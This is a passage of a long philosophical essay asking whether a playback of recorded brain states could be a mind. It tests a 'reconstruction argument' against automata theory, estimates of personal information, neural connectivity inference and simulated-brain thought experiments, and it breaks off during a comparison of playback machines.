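# Could a recording of a person be a mind? Multiple realisability and the argument from reconstruction

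## The argument that a recording is no mind because the person cannot be rebuilt from it

Multiple realisability is the thesis, in the philosophy of mind, that many different physical kinds can realise the same kind of mental state. Hilary Putnam introduced it in 1967, using pain as his example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Multiple Realizability*, he was arguing against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. Humans feel pain, and birds, reptiles and octopuses apparently do too, though their nervous systems differ widely. If the theory were true, all these animals would share a physical-chemical state that occurred when and only when they were in pain. Putnam thought this almost certainly false. Since the theory's defenders took it to hold by natural law, it also had to cover creatures that merely could exist, such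 as silicon androids or Martians full of green slime. Many ordinary things are multiply realisable too. A mousetrap, for example, can be a spring and a bar, a cage, or a sheet of glue.

Suppose that a machine records everything that happens in a brain over an hour and then plays it back, so that the same states occur again in the same order, this time on film or magnetic disk. Most people would deny that the playback thinks or feels anything. But someone who accepts multiple realisability cannot give the film or the disk as the reason, because they have already agreed that the material does not matter. The forum post *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* describes a similar case, in which a computer simulates a brain and later reloads the saved frames from disk. The post finds no reason why it should matter whether the computer calculates each frame or fetches it, and leans,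 with some discomfort, towards calling the playback conscious.

One reply is that a film of someone's afternoon holds too little information to rebuild her, so perhaps her mind was never in it. The film lacks most of her memories and the answers she would have given to questions nobody asked. Judging this reply requires knowing what a computation is and what a recording of one leaves out.

### Computations, tables and traces

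Computationalism is the view that a system has a mind, or a given experience, because it runs the right computation. A payroll program works out the same wages whichever computer runs it, and computationalists think of minds in much the same way. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, spells out how little the view asks of the material. A mousetrap must at least hold a mouse, so a weak photon could never be one. A computation has no such physical job to do. Maudlin's example is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. To run a given program as such a machine, a physical system needs enough distinguishable states, the ability to react to the tape and change it, and enough structure to support the connections between states that the program specifies. (Maudlin states the view in order to attack it, with an imaginary machine called Olympia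 that he designs to repeat a single run.)

Computationalism is narrower than functionalism, the view that the mind is a system of functions of some sort, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) attributes much confusion to conflating the two. Computationalism is also still disputed. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) criticises it, summarising it as the view that the substrate is irrelevant in principle. The argument about recordings matters most to people who accept computationalism, because they need a reason other than the material for denying that a recording is a mind.

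A station turnstile is a complicated enough example for defining the remaining terms. It has two states, locked and unlocked, and a passenger can either put in a coin or push the bar.

| State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| locked | coin | unlocked |
| locked | push | locked |
| unlocked | push | locked |
| unlocked | coin | unlocked |

This is its transition table, the full list of what the machine does next for every state and input, including combinations that never occur. When a passenger pays and walks through, the turnstile goes from locked to unlocked on the coin, and back to locked on the push. That sequence of states and inputs is the trace of the run, and it uses two of the table's four lines. The trace does not determine what would have happened if the passenger had pushed without paying. "Had she pushed without paying, the bar would have held" is a counterfactual, a statement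 of what a system would have done had its input or state been different.

A physical system implements an abstract computation when it really runs that computation. This requires a mapping, a rule for reading physical states as states of the computation. For a turnstile, a fixed bar means "locked" and a free bar means "unlocked". According to Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, the physical states must then change as the computation requires for every input on which it is defined. A match along one actual run is not enough. In their notation, the transition table is a function $\delta: X \times I \to X$, which takes a state from the set $X$ and an input from the set $I$ and gives the next state. The steel turnstile satisfies all four lines of its table. A film of it shows locked, unlocked, locked in the right order, but the pictured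 bar will not hold if a viewer pushes the screen at the wrong moment.

On this definition, playback never implements the computation it repeats, because it reads the recorded states from storage in order, without computing any state from the one before. A computationalist might exclude recordings for this reason, but it is hard to see why an experience happening now should depend on what a system would have done in circumstances that never arose. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) includes this difficulty among the fourteen challenges it classifies. The objection is that computation depends on counterfactuals and consciousness does not. Anyone who takes it seriously will want another reason to exclude recordings, and the information missing from them seems to provide one.

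### The argument in three steps

Set out in full, the reconstruction argument runs:

1. If a process carries out a person's mental computation, the person could be reconstructed from a full description of that process.
2. The person could not be reconstructed from the recording.
3. So the recording does not carry out that computation.

The argument has the same form as "if it had rained, the street would be wet; the street is dry; so it has not rained". It has one small gap, since premise (1) is about a full description of a process and premise (2) is about a recording. The process is playback, and a full description of it includes the stored frames and facts about the player, such as its motor and lamp. Those extra facts would not help anyone rebuild a person. If that is granted, the argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. The remaining question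 is whether the premises are true.

In this argument, reconstructing a person means recovering her transition table and a state from which to start it, so that the new system would go on as she would have, even in situations she never met. Recovering only her outward responses would achieve less. Kanai and Ma show that if we group internal states only by the outputs they would lead to under every possible series of inputs, a suitable lookup table is equivalent to a system with a much richer internal structure. They regard that test of equivalence as too coarse where consciousness is concerned.

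It is also unclear how exact the copy has to be. In the forum discussion *No software/hardware separation in the brain*, a commenter with 23 years in computational neuroscience expects that a rough simulation of a brain would not reproduce our experience precisely, but sees no reason to doubt that it would produce something similar. If that is right, a description could lack the detail needed to rebuild this particular woman but still have enough to produce someone with a mind. Failing to rebuild her would then be weak evidence that there was no mind.

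A bigger difficulty is what "full description" in premise (1) covers. If it covers only the states that the process went through, the premise is false even of the turnstile. The turnstile implemented its table while the passenger walked through, yet a description of those few seconds leaves two lines of the table blank. A description of a living brain during one quiet second would leave out far more. So a defender of the argument has to put more into the description. One way is to add what the process would have done with other inputs. Premise (1) is then very nearly true by definition, but the argument relies on counterfactuals again and no longer offers an independent reason for excluding recordings. The other way is to describe every physical part of the system, including the idle parts, and let the builder work out from the laws of nature what those parts would have done. This keeps premise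 (1) plausible without listing any counterfactuals, but a recording that included the idle parts might then pass the test.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Under premise (1), a recording carries out a person's computation only if the person can be reconstructed from it. To conclude that a recording which fails this condition is no mind, the argument must also assume that a mind requires computation. Maudlin lists a version of this assumption among the commitments of any computational theory of consciousness. Even with it, the argument rules out only this person's computation and does not by itself exclude a recording that carries out some other, simpler one.

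Premise (1) does not support the converse claim that any recording from which engineers could rebuild the person would have a mind. Even if every running brain could be rebuilt from a full description, it does not follow that everything containing such a description is a running brain. A recipe book contains all that a cook needs to make a cake, but no baking goes on inside it. Similarly, a perfect scan of a brain might lie in a drawer for ten years before anyone used it to restore its owner, and few people would conclude that the scan had been thinking all that time.

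In the forum discussion *The conscious tape*, by contrast, one contributor argues that a computational analysis must give the same result for an algorithm and its machine once both have been translated onto a Turing machine's tape. On this argument, any feature lost in translation is one the translator forgot to write down. The contributor considers analysing the process of computation itself, for instance by how many bits it erases, but finds it hard to believe that consciousness is a pattern of waste heat. This is a fair objection to identifying consciousness with waste heat, but a weaker objection to appealing to process in general, because a computationalist can distinguish a tape in use by a machine from one on a shelf by the succession of states, each bringing about the next, without mentioning heat.

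### A whole person or one episode

Maudlin distinguishes the capacity for consciousness from its exercise, which is a problem for the reconstruction argument. If someone has a toothache for five minutes, then according to the computational theory, as Maudlin formulates it, there must be a program, a tape state and a sequence of machine states such that any machine running that program on that tape through that sequence has the same kind of experience while it does so. The theory doesn't require the program to contain the rest of the person's mind, and perhaps a fairly modest program is enough for a toothache. A machine running it would have the pain, but nobody could use it to reconstruct the person who had the toothache, with her languages and her memories of school.

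So premise (1) is doubtful if it moves from the computation behind an episode to the reconstruction of a whole person. If both premises are instead about the episode, premise (1) looks safe, but premise (2) is hard to defend, since a good recording is meant to bring back the states of an episode. (Whether this also brings back the experience is the original question, and one cannot assume an answer to it here.) The argument is strongest when both premises are about the whole person, but then its conclusion is about the whole person too. It would show that the playback is not running her mind, and it would leave open whether the playback contains the five minutes of pain.

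### Three kinds of recording

How believable premise (2) is depends heavily on what the recording stores. A film of behaviour stores the least, only what the person did and how she looked and sounded. The forum post *Time, Panpsychism, and Substrate Independence* describes an alien who simulates a whole community, records one inhabitant, Mary, and then runs the simulation again with the recording in her place. Her neighbours notice nothing, because they act exactly as before and the recorded replies always fit. The alien also records Mary's thoughts and feelings, but a commenter treats the second Mary as a duplicate in behaviour only, and points out that replacing a simulated person with a behavioural copy loses the counterfactual possibilities. If one neighbour had asked a different question, the recording would still have answered the old one. Premise (2) is easy to accept for a film of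 behaviour, because a great many different minds could have produced the same behaviour.

A recording can also be of a person's neural activity. In the forum thread *Shawn Mikula on Brain Preservation Protocols and Extensions*, Mikula, who works on preserving brains so that researchers can trace their wiring, imagines recording whether each of 100 billion neurons is firing at each millisecond of one second. Each millisecond becomes a black-and-white image about 333,000 pixels on a side, with one pixel for each neuron. The thousand images make a looping animated GIF of some 12 terabytes before compression. Mikula finds it absurd that the GIF should be conscious and takes this to count against computationalism. Another participant replies that in a real simulation one state depends on another, whereas deleting a pixel from one frame of the GIF leaves the next frame unchanged. A third contrasts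 an emulator, which runs an old console game, with a video of somebody playing it.

Mikula's answer to the first of these replies comes close to premise (2). He proposes to add the missing dependence by letting each pixel be a function of all the pixels one step earlier,

$$X_i(t) = f(i, X_1(t-1), \dots, X_n(t-1)),$$

and he remarks that the resulting equations are generally underdetermined. In other words, many different functions $f$ fit the same thousand frames, and the frames alone cannot tell a builder which of them was at work in the original brain. Somebody else in the thread suggests giving a person the first frame and a set of rules for neural behaviour, and having that person work out the later frames in a gigantic notebook, which might generate consciousness. It might, but the rules would have to come from somewhere other than the GIF. General neuroscience could supply the way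 neurons behave. It could not supply the pattern of connections in this one brain, and a record of firings does not list them.

A person could be rebuilt from a complete recording, which stores every part of a system's state at every moment, including parts that did not change. For a brain, that means every synapse in every frame, whether or not a signal crossed it during the recording. A builder who knew the laws governing those parts would need only a single frame. Premise (2) therefore looks false of such a recording. If it is false, the reconstruction argument gives no reason to deny that playing the recording back carries out the person's mental computation.

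## What a recording reveals about a small machine and about a person

A complete recording is the extreme case, since most recordings leave things out. Whether premise (2) is true of an incomplete recording depends on how much a builder could fill in. Nobody can calculate this for a brain, but we can calculate it for a small machine by counting.

Take a machine with three states, A, B and C, and two inputs, 0 and 1. Its transition table has six entries.

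| State | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | A |
| B | C | A |
| C | C | B |

"B0" means the entry that gives the next state when the machine is in B and receives a 0. Each entry could be any of the three states, so a machine of this size has $3^6 = 729$ possible tables. A builder who knows the states and inputs, and thinks all the tables equally likely, needs $\log_2 729 \approx 9.51$ bits of information to identify the right one.

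### Counting the tables that fit a trace

Suppose the machine starts in A and receives the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0. It moves to B, C, B and C. The fourth step repeats the second, so the run uses only three table entries, A0, B0 and C1. A builder with the trace can copy those three into a new table but has to guess A1, B1 and C0. Each of these could be any of three states, so $3^3 = 27$ tables fit the trace, and about 4.75 of the table's 9.51 bits are missing.

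If the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 instead, the machine goes through A, A, B, A, B, C, C, B. This run uses all six entries, so only one table fits and the builder can reconstruct the machine exactly.

In general, for a set of states $S$, a set of inputs $I$ and a trace that uses $k$ distinct entries, the number of tables that fit is

$$|S|^{|S||I|-k}.$$

For the turnstile, whose trace used two of four lines, this gives $2^{4-2} = 4$ tables. The formula does not include the length of the recording. If the three-state machine started in A and received a million 1s, it would stay in A and use only one entry, so 243 tables would fit the result. Six well-chosen inputs (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1) determine the whole table.

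The count assumes that the trace includes the states. A list of the inputs alone fits all 729 tables. The count also assumes that the builder doesn't know how the entries are related, but our table follows a simple pattern. It describes a pointer on a scale with three places, where a 0 moves the pointer up one place, a 1 moves it down one place, and the pointer stops at the ends. A builder who knew all this except which input moved the pointer up would have two tables to choose between, and the first step of the short run, from A to B on a 0, would show which was right. So the four-step trace lacks half the information needed by a builder who doesn't know the pattern, but none of the information needed by one who does.

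### Playback and the stripped machine

Playing back the seven-step trace computes no more than playing back the four-step one, since the player only fetches stored states in both cases. But a builder with no other knowledge can reconstruct the machine only from the longer trace, so the reconstruction argument would rule out only the shorter recording. If playback doesn't compute, the reason must apply to both recordings, so it can't be that entries are missing.

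Now suppose that an engineer removes the parts of the original machine that produce the entries A1, B1 and C0. On the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, the stripped machine still computes every step. It moves to B because it was in A and received a 0, as the original did. If it receives a 1 while in A, it jams. Chang (1963), in *Automata and Sequential Machines, A Survey*, calls such a machine "incomplete", meaning that its next state is not defined for every pair of state and input. Even a perfect description of the stripped machine would not determine the original's full table, since 27 tables agree with it.

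It is disputed whether the stripped machine performs the same computation as the original on this run. Kanai and Ma's standard covers every input, so by that standard the stripped machine runs only a smaller computation with three entries. The definitions in Chang's survey also separate the two machines, because under them two states are equivalent only if both accept the same series of inputs. Someone who thinks of the computation as an event that happens over four steps can reply that the stripped machine still has every part involved. For minds, the disagreement is over whether unused parts can matter to an experience, the question behind Maudlin's Olympia.

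Neither answer helps the reconstruction argument. If the stripped machine performs the original's computation, premise (1) is false, because the machine carries out the computation without allowing reconstruction. If it does not, the reason is that it would have gone wrong on inputs it never received. That reason would rule out playback without any appeal to what a builder could recover.

### Identifying a machine from outside

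A film of a person does not show the states of her brain. To make the small machine comparable, we can put it in a closed box with a lamp that is lit only when the machine is in A. In the short run, an observer sees the lamp on at the start and off after each of the four inputs. Of the 729 tables, 180 would produce this, compared with 27 when the states were visible. Half of the 180 differ from the other half only in which of the two dark states is called B. Apart from this naming, the longer run surprisingly leaves open only whether a 1 takes the machine from C to B or leaves it in C.

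Edward F. Moore studied this kind of problem in a 1956 paper of thought experiments on what he called sequential machines. Gill (1965), in *On the Bound to the Memory of a Sequential Machine*, restates the question as how many inputs an experimenter must apply to work out the whole table, up to a renaming of the states, without opening the machine and tracing its circuits. The question assumes that the number of states has a known limit, that the machine can get from any state to any other, and that no smaller machine behaves in the same way. Without the limit, an observer could never rule out a larger machine that behaves differently after some longer series of inputs.

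Some of Moore's results are encouraging. Chang reports that, in a machine with $n$ distinguishable states, an experimenter can tell any two states apart with $n-1$ inputs. An experimenter who already knows the machine's table can find out which state it ended up in with at most $n(n-1)/2$ inputs. For a machine with three states, the first task takes two inputs and the second takes at most three.

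Finding an unknown table can be far harder. Yannakakis's lecture slides, *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, credit Moore with the example of a machine built like a combination lock, which reveals its last state only after exactly the right series of inputs. With $d$ inputs and $n$ states, the experimenter may have to try all $d^{\,n-1}$ combinations. A lock with two inputs and 41 states has about 1.1 trillion. A person might have reactions like this too. For example, only one particular tune might bring back a certain memory, and years of film could miss it.

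Checking a machine is easy if all its states look different from outside. Yannakakis notes that a tester then only has to make the machine go through every transition once to confirm that it matches a given design, provided it has no extra states. The seven-step run of the three-state machine does this. If there are hidden extra states, the problem of the combination lock returns, because a machine can match its design on every ordinary test and depart from it after one unusual series of inputs.

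The right kind of help changes the picture. Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, let the learner put two kinds of question to a teacher. For the boxed machine, the learner may ask whether a given series of inputs would leave the lamp lit, or may propose a complete machine and ask whether it is correct. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher supplies a series of inputs on which it fails. Angluin showed that a learner with both kinds of question can always identify the machine exactly. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford (2017) put the number of proposals at no more than the number of states $m$, and the number of questions about single series at no more than

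$$(m + m|\Sigma|)\,m + m \log n,$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the number of inputs and $n$ the length of the longest counterexample. For the 41-state lock this comes to roughly 5,300 questions in place of a trillion attempts. The saving is possible because the teacher, in correcting a wrong proposal, gives the combination away.

Questions about single series would not be enough without the teacher's corrections. Lecture notes from the University of Warsaw point out that infinitely many languages (here, sets of input series that leave the lamp lit) agree with any finite collection of such answers. A recording offers even less, because it contains only the answers to questions that happened to come up while it was being made, and nobody can ask it a new one. Giantamidis and Tripakis (2016) describe an algorithm for learners that have example traces but no one to ask. It turns the traces into an incomplete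 machine and then fills the gaps with self-loops, so that any untried input leaves the machine in the same state. Filling the gaps in our short trace this way gives the right answer for A1 and C0 but the wrong one for B1.

### From a table to a brain

If the builder relied on the counting formula alone and had to copy the table entry by entry, no recording of a person's firing neurons would be enough to rebuild the brain. If we describe each of 100 billion neurons only as firing or not firing, the brain has $2^{100{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ states. A life of eighty years contains about $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ milliseconds, so even a recording of every millisecond would cover a vanishingly small part of the table.

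But a brain is more like the pointer on its scale than like an arbitrary table. Its wiring and the general behaviour of neurons together generate the whole table, including the entries for situations that never arise. A builder who knew how neurons generally behave would need only the wiring and a starting state. The wiring is still an enormous amount of information, but it is finite, and we can roughly estimate its size.

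In *How many persons can there be*, Sandberg (2012) makes such an estimate to argue against rebuilding people from their emails, life recordings, personality tests and genomes. He assumes the builder has unlimited computing power but limited information. Personality tests provide almost no information. Even if a test could detect differences of 1% on each of the five standard traits, there would be $10^{10}$ possible results, or about 33 bits. Two people could get identical results and still speak different languages and have different politics.

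For the wiring, Sandberg assumes $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{15}$ synapses, the connections between neurons. Specifying which pairs of neurons the synapses join takes about 23 petabits (a petabit is $10^{15}$ bits). That much precision is unnecessary, since people lose synapses all the time and remain the same person. He therefore assumes that two brains that share 90% of their connections make the same person, which lowers the requirement to about 20 petabits.

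He then compares this with how much information a person's behaviour reveals. A body has about 639 muscles, and even if all of them moved visibly ten times a second, the movements would carry only a few kilobits per second. Speech carries a few bits per second, and the average person's email about 41 bits per second, much of it computer-generated headers. At a generous 10 kilobits per second, an observer would need 63,377 years to collect 20 petabits. At a megabit per second it would still take 633 years. An eighty-year life at the lower rate would yield about 25 terabits, roughly an eighth of one per cent of the target, assuming the person never repeats herself.

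The 20-petabit figure could be too low or too high. The 90% threshold is a guess, and Sandberg admits that losing a few connections in the wrong place can have large effects. But his count also includes every way of joining $10^{11}$ neurons with $10^{15}$ synapses, and almost none of those arrangements would be a human brain. Knowledge of how brains develop would reduce the figure, perhaps by a lot, but it would have to fall about eight-hundredfold before eighty years of behaviour could be enough.

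### Why a recording of everything she saw is not enough

Recording a person's experiences throughout her life might seem to make up for her low output, because far more information enters a person than leaves her, and experience may make us who we are. Sandberg puts the maximum flow from the senses at about 200 megabits per second, or $5 \times 10^{17}$ bits over eighty years. That is 25 times the size of his target, and he thought in 2012 that storing it might soon be practical.

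His objection is that these are the wrong bits. Two programs that start out different can behave quite differently, and even store different things, when given the same input. Babies already differ in personality, and some processes in the brain are probably chaotic, so that small initial differences grow exponentially. A life recording therefore also needs the state of the brain before the recording began. The genome helps little. One person's genome differs from a baseline human genome by perhaps 20 megabytes, and it does not determine the brain's wiring, which develops partly at random and is influenced by the womb.

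A list of the three-state machine's inputs fits every possible table, so it can't show which table the machine follows. A camera on a woman's glasses has a similar problem because it records mostly inputs. It also records what she says and where she chooses to look, which reveal something about her, but Sandberg's estimates suggest that it captures this information at less than a thousandth of the rate of the inputs.

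Chalmers (2014) is more hopeful. In *Mind Uploading*, he discusses reconstructive uploading, which means building a computer emulation of a person from records such as writings, audio and video, genetic material, medical data, brain scans and the testimony of people who knew her. He thinks a superintelligent AI could reconstruct much of a person even from limited records, because a human being's structure is subject to so many constraints. With extensive video and detailed brain images, it might in principle produce something close to a functional isomorph of the original, a system whose parts are organised and interact in the same way.

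This conflicts with Sandberg's conclusion less than it seems to. Sandberg excludes direct access to the nervous system and concludes that the missing information would have to come from the brain. Chalmers makes his strongest claim about a combination of records that includes detailed images of the brain. They do disagree about how far general knowledge of human beings can make up for ignorance of one of them, and neither gives a figure. Knowing that all humans have a visual cortex is useful for building a person, but much less useful for finding out what a particular woman remembers of her grandmother.

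Chalmers also asks whether a person rebuilt in this way would be the original. If someone reconstructed Einstein from records, a pessimist would regard the result as a copy, and an optimist would compare it to Einstein waking from a long coma. Chalmers is unsure about the related case of destructive uploading, in which a scan destroys the original brain. Premise (2) does not depend on the answer, because reconstruction, as the argument uses the term, does not require the original person to survive.

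### From recorded activity to wiring

A recording of neurons, by contrast, has enough bits. Mikula's imagined GIF stores $10^{14}$ bits per second, so it would reach Sandberg's 20 petabits in 200 seconds. Most of its pixels are predictable because neurons are usually silent, but if each neuron fired independently about once a second, five hours of recording would still contain that much information after compression. It is harder to tell whether that information is about the wiring. Neuroscientists have worked on this question for decades, because recording many neurons is often easier than tracing their connections.

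The review *Advances in large-scale electrophysiology with high-density microelectrode arrays* distinguishes structural connectivity (the physical synapses) from functional connectivity (statistical correlation between neurons' firing). Effective connectivity is the directed influence of one neuron on another. Recorded activity directly reveals only the correlations. If two neurons fire together, one may drive the other, or a third may drive both.

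Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found that this confusion can persist even with unlimited recordings from every cell in a circuit. Sophisticated methods tended to infer connections between unconnected neurons whose activity was highly correlated. The error arises when the model used for inference does not match how the network behaves, and they regard some mismatch as inevitable in practice. The error is worst in strongly recurrent networks, where neurons feed back on one another a great deal. Real cortex may well be like this, as a seminar abstract on World Wide reports that the motor cortex of macaques operates in a strongly recurrent regime.

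That result supports premise (2) less than it appears to, because the bias comes from the builder's wrong model. The reconstruction argument is about what the recording contains, and it allows the builder to know the laws that neurons obey. A builder who knew those laws might recover the right wiring from the same data.

Recent work shows how this could go. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, derive equations that hold for a broad class of model networks, whatever the details of the individual neurons. A signal that crosses one synapse arrives sooner than a signal that goes through several, so direct connections produce fast peaks in the correlation between two neurons, and indirect routes produce slower ones. At high frequencies the direct connections dominate, and for neurons $i$ and $j$

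$$C_{ij} \simeq V_{ij}C_{jj} + C_{ii}V_{ji}^{*}.$$

Here $C_{ij}$ measures how the firing of the two neurons varies together, $C_{ii}$ and $C_{jj}$ describe how each varies by itself, and $V_{ij}$ is the direct effect of $j$ on $i$. The asterisk marks a complex conjugate, which is equivalent to reversing the time lag. The equation has two unknowns, $V_{ij}$ and $V_{ji}$, but an effect comes after its cause, so the timing of the peaks separates them.

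They tested the method on a simulated network of 1,000 neurons, recording only 200 of them for 5.6 hours. After comparing the inferred connection strengths with the true ones, they conclude that a network's connectivity can be recovered from its activity. They say a builder need not see the whole network or know exactly how its neurons work. The method requires the activity to be stationary (its statistics stay constant over time) and asynchronous (the neurons' activity does not rise and fall together in large collective patterns). A woman's brain during an eventful afternoon may not meet these conditions. $V_{ij}$ also includes the responsiveness of the receiving neuron as well as the synapse, so recovering the physical wiring would take some further work.

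Other methods need less data. In *Graph neural network approach for inferring neuronal connectivity*, Gupta, Neveu and Byrne (2026) present CircuitGNN, a tool that achieved high precision with recordings as short as four minutes. It worked on circuits of up to about 750 neurons and remained robust when 20% or 40% of the neurons were hidden. It also detected connections growing stronger or weaker, as they do during learning. This matters for rebuilding a person, because a person's wiring changes slightly over the course of a recording.

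Some kinds of activity reveal more about a network's wiring than others. Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, simulated cultures of 512 neurons, varying the strength of the excitatory connections and the amount of background noise. Their method generally recovered the wiring best when the activity was most varied, between everything firing at once and mere noise, though the pattern was weaker in networks made up of nearly separate modules. Bursts that sweep through a whole network are particularly unhelpful, because almost every neuron then seems to influence every other. Likewise, a million identical inputs to the three-state machine revealed less than six different ones. Barjuan and colleagues still warn against treating inferred connections as the physical wiring.

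Experimenters can also intervene. Das and Fiete suggest suppressing a circuit to move it far from its usual equilibrium, which might reduce the false connections. Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, finds in simulated networks that stimulation makes the wiring easier to identify but disturbs the circuit's own dynamics, so the best amount depends on how many neurons the experimenter can measure. *Rapid learning of neural circuitry from holographic ensemble stimulation* describes laboratory experiments in which researchers stimulate chosen neurons, singly or in groups, and look for responses in a receiving cell. This is close to Angluin's first kind of question. Like her questions, it requires something that can respond, in this case a living circuit, so it can't be done with a finished recording.

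Whether premise (2) is true depends mostly on the kind of recording. It is almost certainly true of a film of behaviour, and probably true of a life recording, however long, because neither captures the brain that took in the experiences. It is also true of Mikula's single second of recording. If neurons fired at random about once a second, more than a third of them would not fire during that second, and a neuron that does not fire leaves no sign of where its outgoing connections lead.

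Many hours of varied activity from every neuron might be enough to recover the wiring. The largest of these tests used about a thousand simulated neurons, a hundred-millionth of the number in a human brain, so nobody can be confident that it would be. But nobody can take premise (2) for granted either, because its truth would depend on how varied the woman's day had been and on whether anyone had stimulated her neurons during it. A player would run through the stored frames in the same way whether or not the premise was true.

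## A complete recording of a simulated brain

The builder of a simulated brain doesn't need to infer its wiring from its activity, because the computer can save everything. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, the forum post about reloading saved frames, describes a brain and its surroundings simulated on a three-dimensional grid of cells, each holding a number. At every step, the computer applies the same fixed rule to every cell, working out its next number from the numbers in and around it. Computer scientists call this a cellular automaton. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life, which has a flat grid of cells that are either on or off. If exactly three of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell will be on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it goes off. Even with a rule this simple, a large enough grid can carry out any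 computation that an ordinary computer can.

Nothing enters or leaves the post's grid. If the brain belongs to a woman in a kitchen, the woman, the kitchen and the rain outside are all patterns of numbers. The computer updates the grid, say, 10,000 times a second and saves every frame (the number in every cell). Later it loads the frames into its memory in order, without applying the rule. The post stipulates that loading a frame takes as long as calculating one, so the memory goes through the same states for the same lengths of time as it did during the simulation.

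Premise (2), that nobody could reconstruct the person from the recording, is false here. If $x_t$ is the frame at step $t$ and $F$ is the rule applied to the whole grid, then

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t), \qquad x_{t+n} = F^{n}(x_t),$$

where $F^n$ means applying the rule $n$ times. A builder who has the rule and any single frame can load that frame and let the computer carry on. The woman continues from that moment, and goes on past the point where the recording stops. The builder can also find out what she would have done if the phone had rung, by editing the cells of the kitchen and applying the rule to the edited frame.

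A defender of premise (2) could object that the rule is not in the recording. We allowed the builder of a biological brain to know the laws of nature, but a programmer chose this rule. The builder could usually work it out from the frames, however. In the Game of Life, the next state of a cell depends on nine cells, so the rule has $2^9 = 512$ entries, and two successive frames show one entry for every cell on the grid. In three dimensions, with 26 neighbours, the rule would have about 134 million entries, still few compared with the number of cells needed to hold a brain. The builder would have to guess any entries that never turned up. But the programmer could also write the rule on the disk's label, which for the Game of Life takes two or three sentences. Adding the label might turn a recording that fails the test into one that passes, but it is hard to believe that it could give the playback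 a mind.

So anyone who denies that this playback is a mind needs a reason other than missing information. To restart the person, a builder would need only the wiring and one frame, and the recording contains far more than that. *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, another forum post, allows one byte for each of the brain's 120 trillion synapses. Each frame would then take 120 terabytes, and a second of frames a millisecond apart would take 120 petabytes. (A commenter doubts that one byte is enough.) The estimate leaves out the wiring, but on Sandberg's figure of 20 petabits, that would add only about 2.5 petabytes, because the computer would have to store it only once.

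### Frames that stay on the disk

*Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* then asks whether the frames need to be loaded into memory at all. The numbers are the same on the disk as in memory, and memory chips have no special power to make them conscious. The writer can no longer quite believe that the mind is conscious, but finds it hard to say why. If it were, the order of its experiences would follow the order of the frames on the disk, and a drive sitting on a shelf would contain someone living through an afternoon.

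The frames on the shelf pass the reconstruction test as easily as the frames in memory. A single detailed scan of a brain passes too, even if it is stored in a file that no computer is running. Kent (2017) points out in *Replication Ethics* that one scan would be enough to emulate the same person any number of times. Since scanning would probably cost much more than copying, emulating one person a thousand times would be cheaper than emulating a thousand people once each.

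A commenter on *The conscious tape* asks whether it would be enough to keep a sealed machine's initial state and start a counter, since its state at step $N$ can be written as the initial state plus the number $N$. By the formula above, the first frame, the rule and the number do determine frame $N$ exactly. A scan with a stopwatch beside it would therefore give a builder as much information as the playback at that moment. Another commenter replies that we could describe a comatose patient in the same way, and nobody would call the patient well because a stopwatch was running. The first commenter points out that a patient who woke up would respond to the world, whereas the sealed machine has no inputs. That difference may be a reason to care less about starting the machine, but starting a stopwatch still doesn't run the machine.

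Some people are willing to drop the requirement that a simulation be run. Regehr, in *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, discusses Hashlife, an algorithm that can skip very large numbers of steps in the Game of Life, and wonders whether setting up the initial conditions might be enough to make a simulation real. In Anthony Aguirre's story *a simulacrum of revenge*, a djinn who wants a simulated man to suffer finds that it can compute his state at any time without computing the steps in between. It starts to worry whether a tenth of the steps would produce a tenth of the suffering, and whether a single step in which he remembers suffering would count.

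Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) makes a similar suggestion about the order and position of the frames. Its hero runs a simulated copy of himself, computes the copy's states in scrambled order, and then scatters them across thousands of processors and through time. The copy notices nothing. Egan concedes in *The Dust Theory* that nobody could compute the state ten seconds ahead without computing the states in between. He also agrees that the experiments prove nothing, because the copy's final state, including any report that all went well, was certain from the start. But he has not heard a convincing logical refutation of the idea. He answers the objection that conscious states must cause one another by saying that, on this theory, causality is only correlation between states. His own doubt is empirical. If every scattered arrangement that contained an observer were real, observers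 surrounded by chaos would vastly outnumber observers in an orderly universe like ours. Scattering the frames makes no difference to reconstruction, because a builder who has the rule needs to find only one of them.

### From playback to machine Q

In April 1999, members of a mailing list tried to work out what a playback lacks. Nick Bostrom had suggested that the states of a real process cause one another, unlike the parts of a mere pattern. In reply, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Subjective counterfactuals*, described a series of machines that lie between playback and computation. He used Turing machines, but the examples work just as well on the grid. In every machine, the record matches what the rule would produce, so the same frames appear in memory in the same order.

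| Machine | Source of the next frame in memory | If a stray particle had changed one cell |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | the rule | the change would spread |
| Plain playback | the record | the next frame would wipe it out |
| Compute and discard | the record, after the machine throws away the computed frame | the next frame would wipe it out |
| Record overrules | the rule, though the record would replace a frame that differed | the next frame would wipe it out |
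| Machine Q | the record, though the computed frame would replace one that differed | the change would spread |

Yudkowsky guesses that plain playback is not conscious, because no frame causes the next. The compute-and-discard machine adds a great deal of physical activity, because it applies the rule to every cell as the original run did. But it then discards each result and loads the recorded frame. If a frame had been different, the discarded result would have been different too, but the next frame in memory would have been the same.

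When the record can override the computation, the machine computes each frame in memory from the one before, compares it with the recorded frame, and keeps it because the two match. This is physically the original run with a comparison added, but its counterfactual behaviour is the same as in compute and discard, because the machine would have used the recorded frame if the two had differed.

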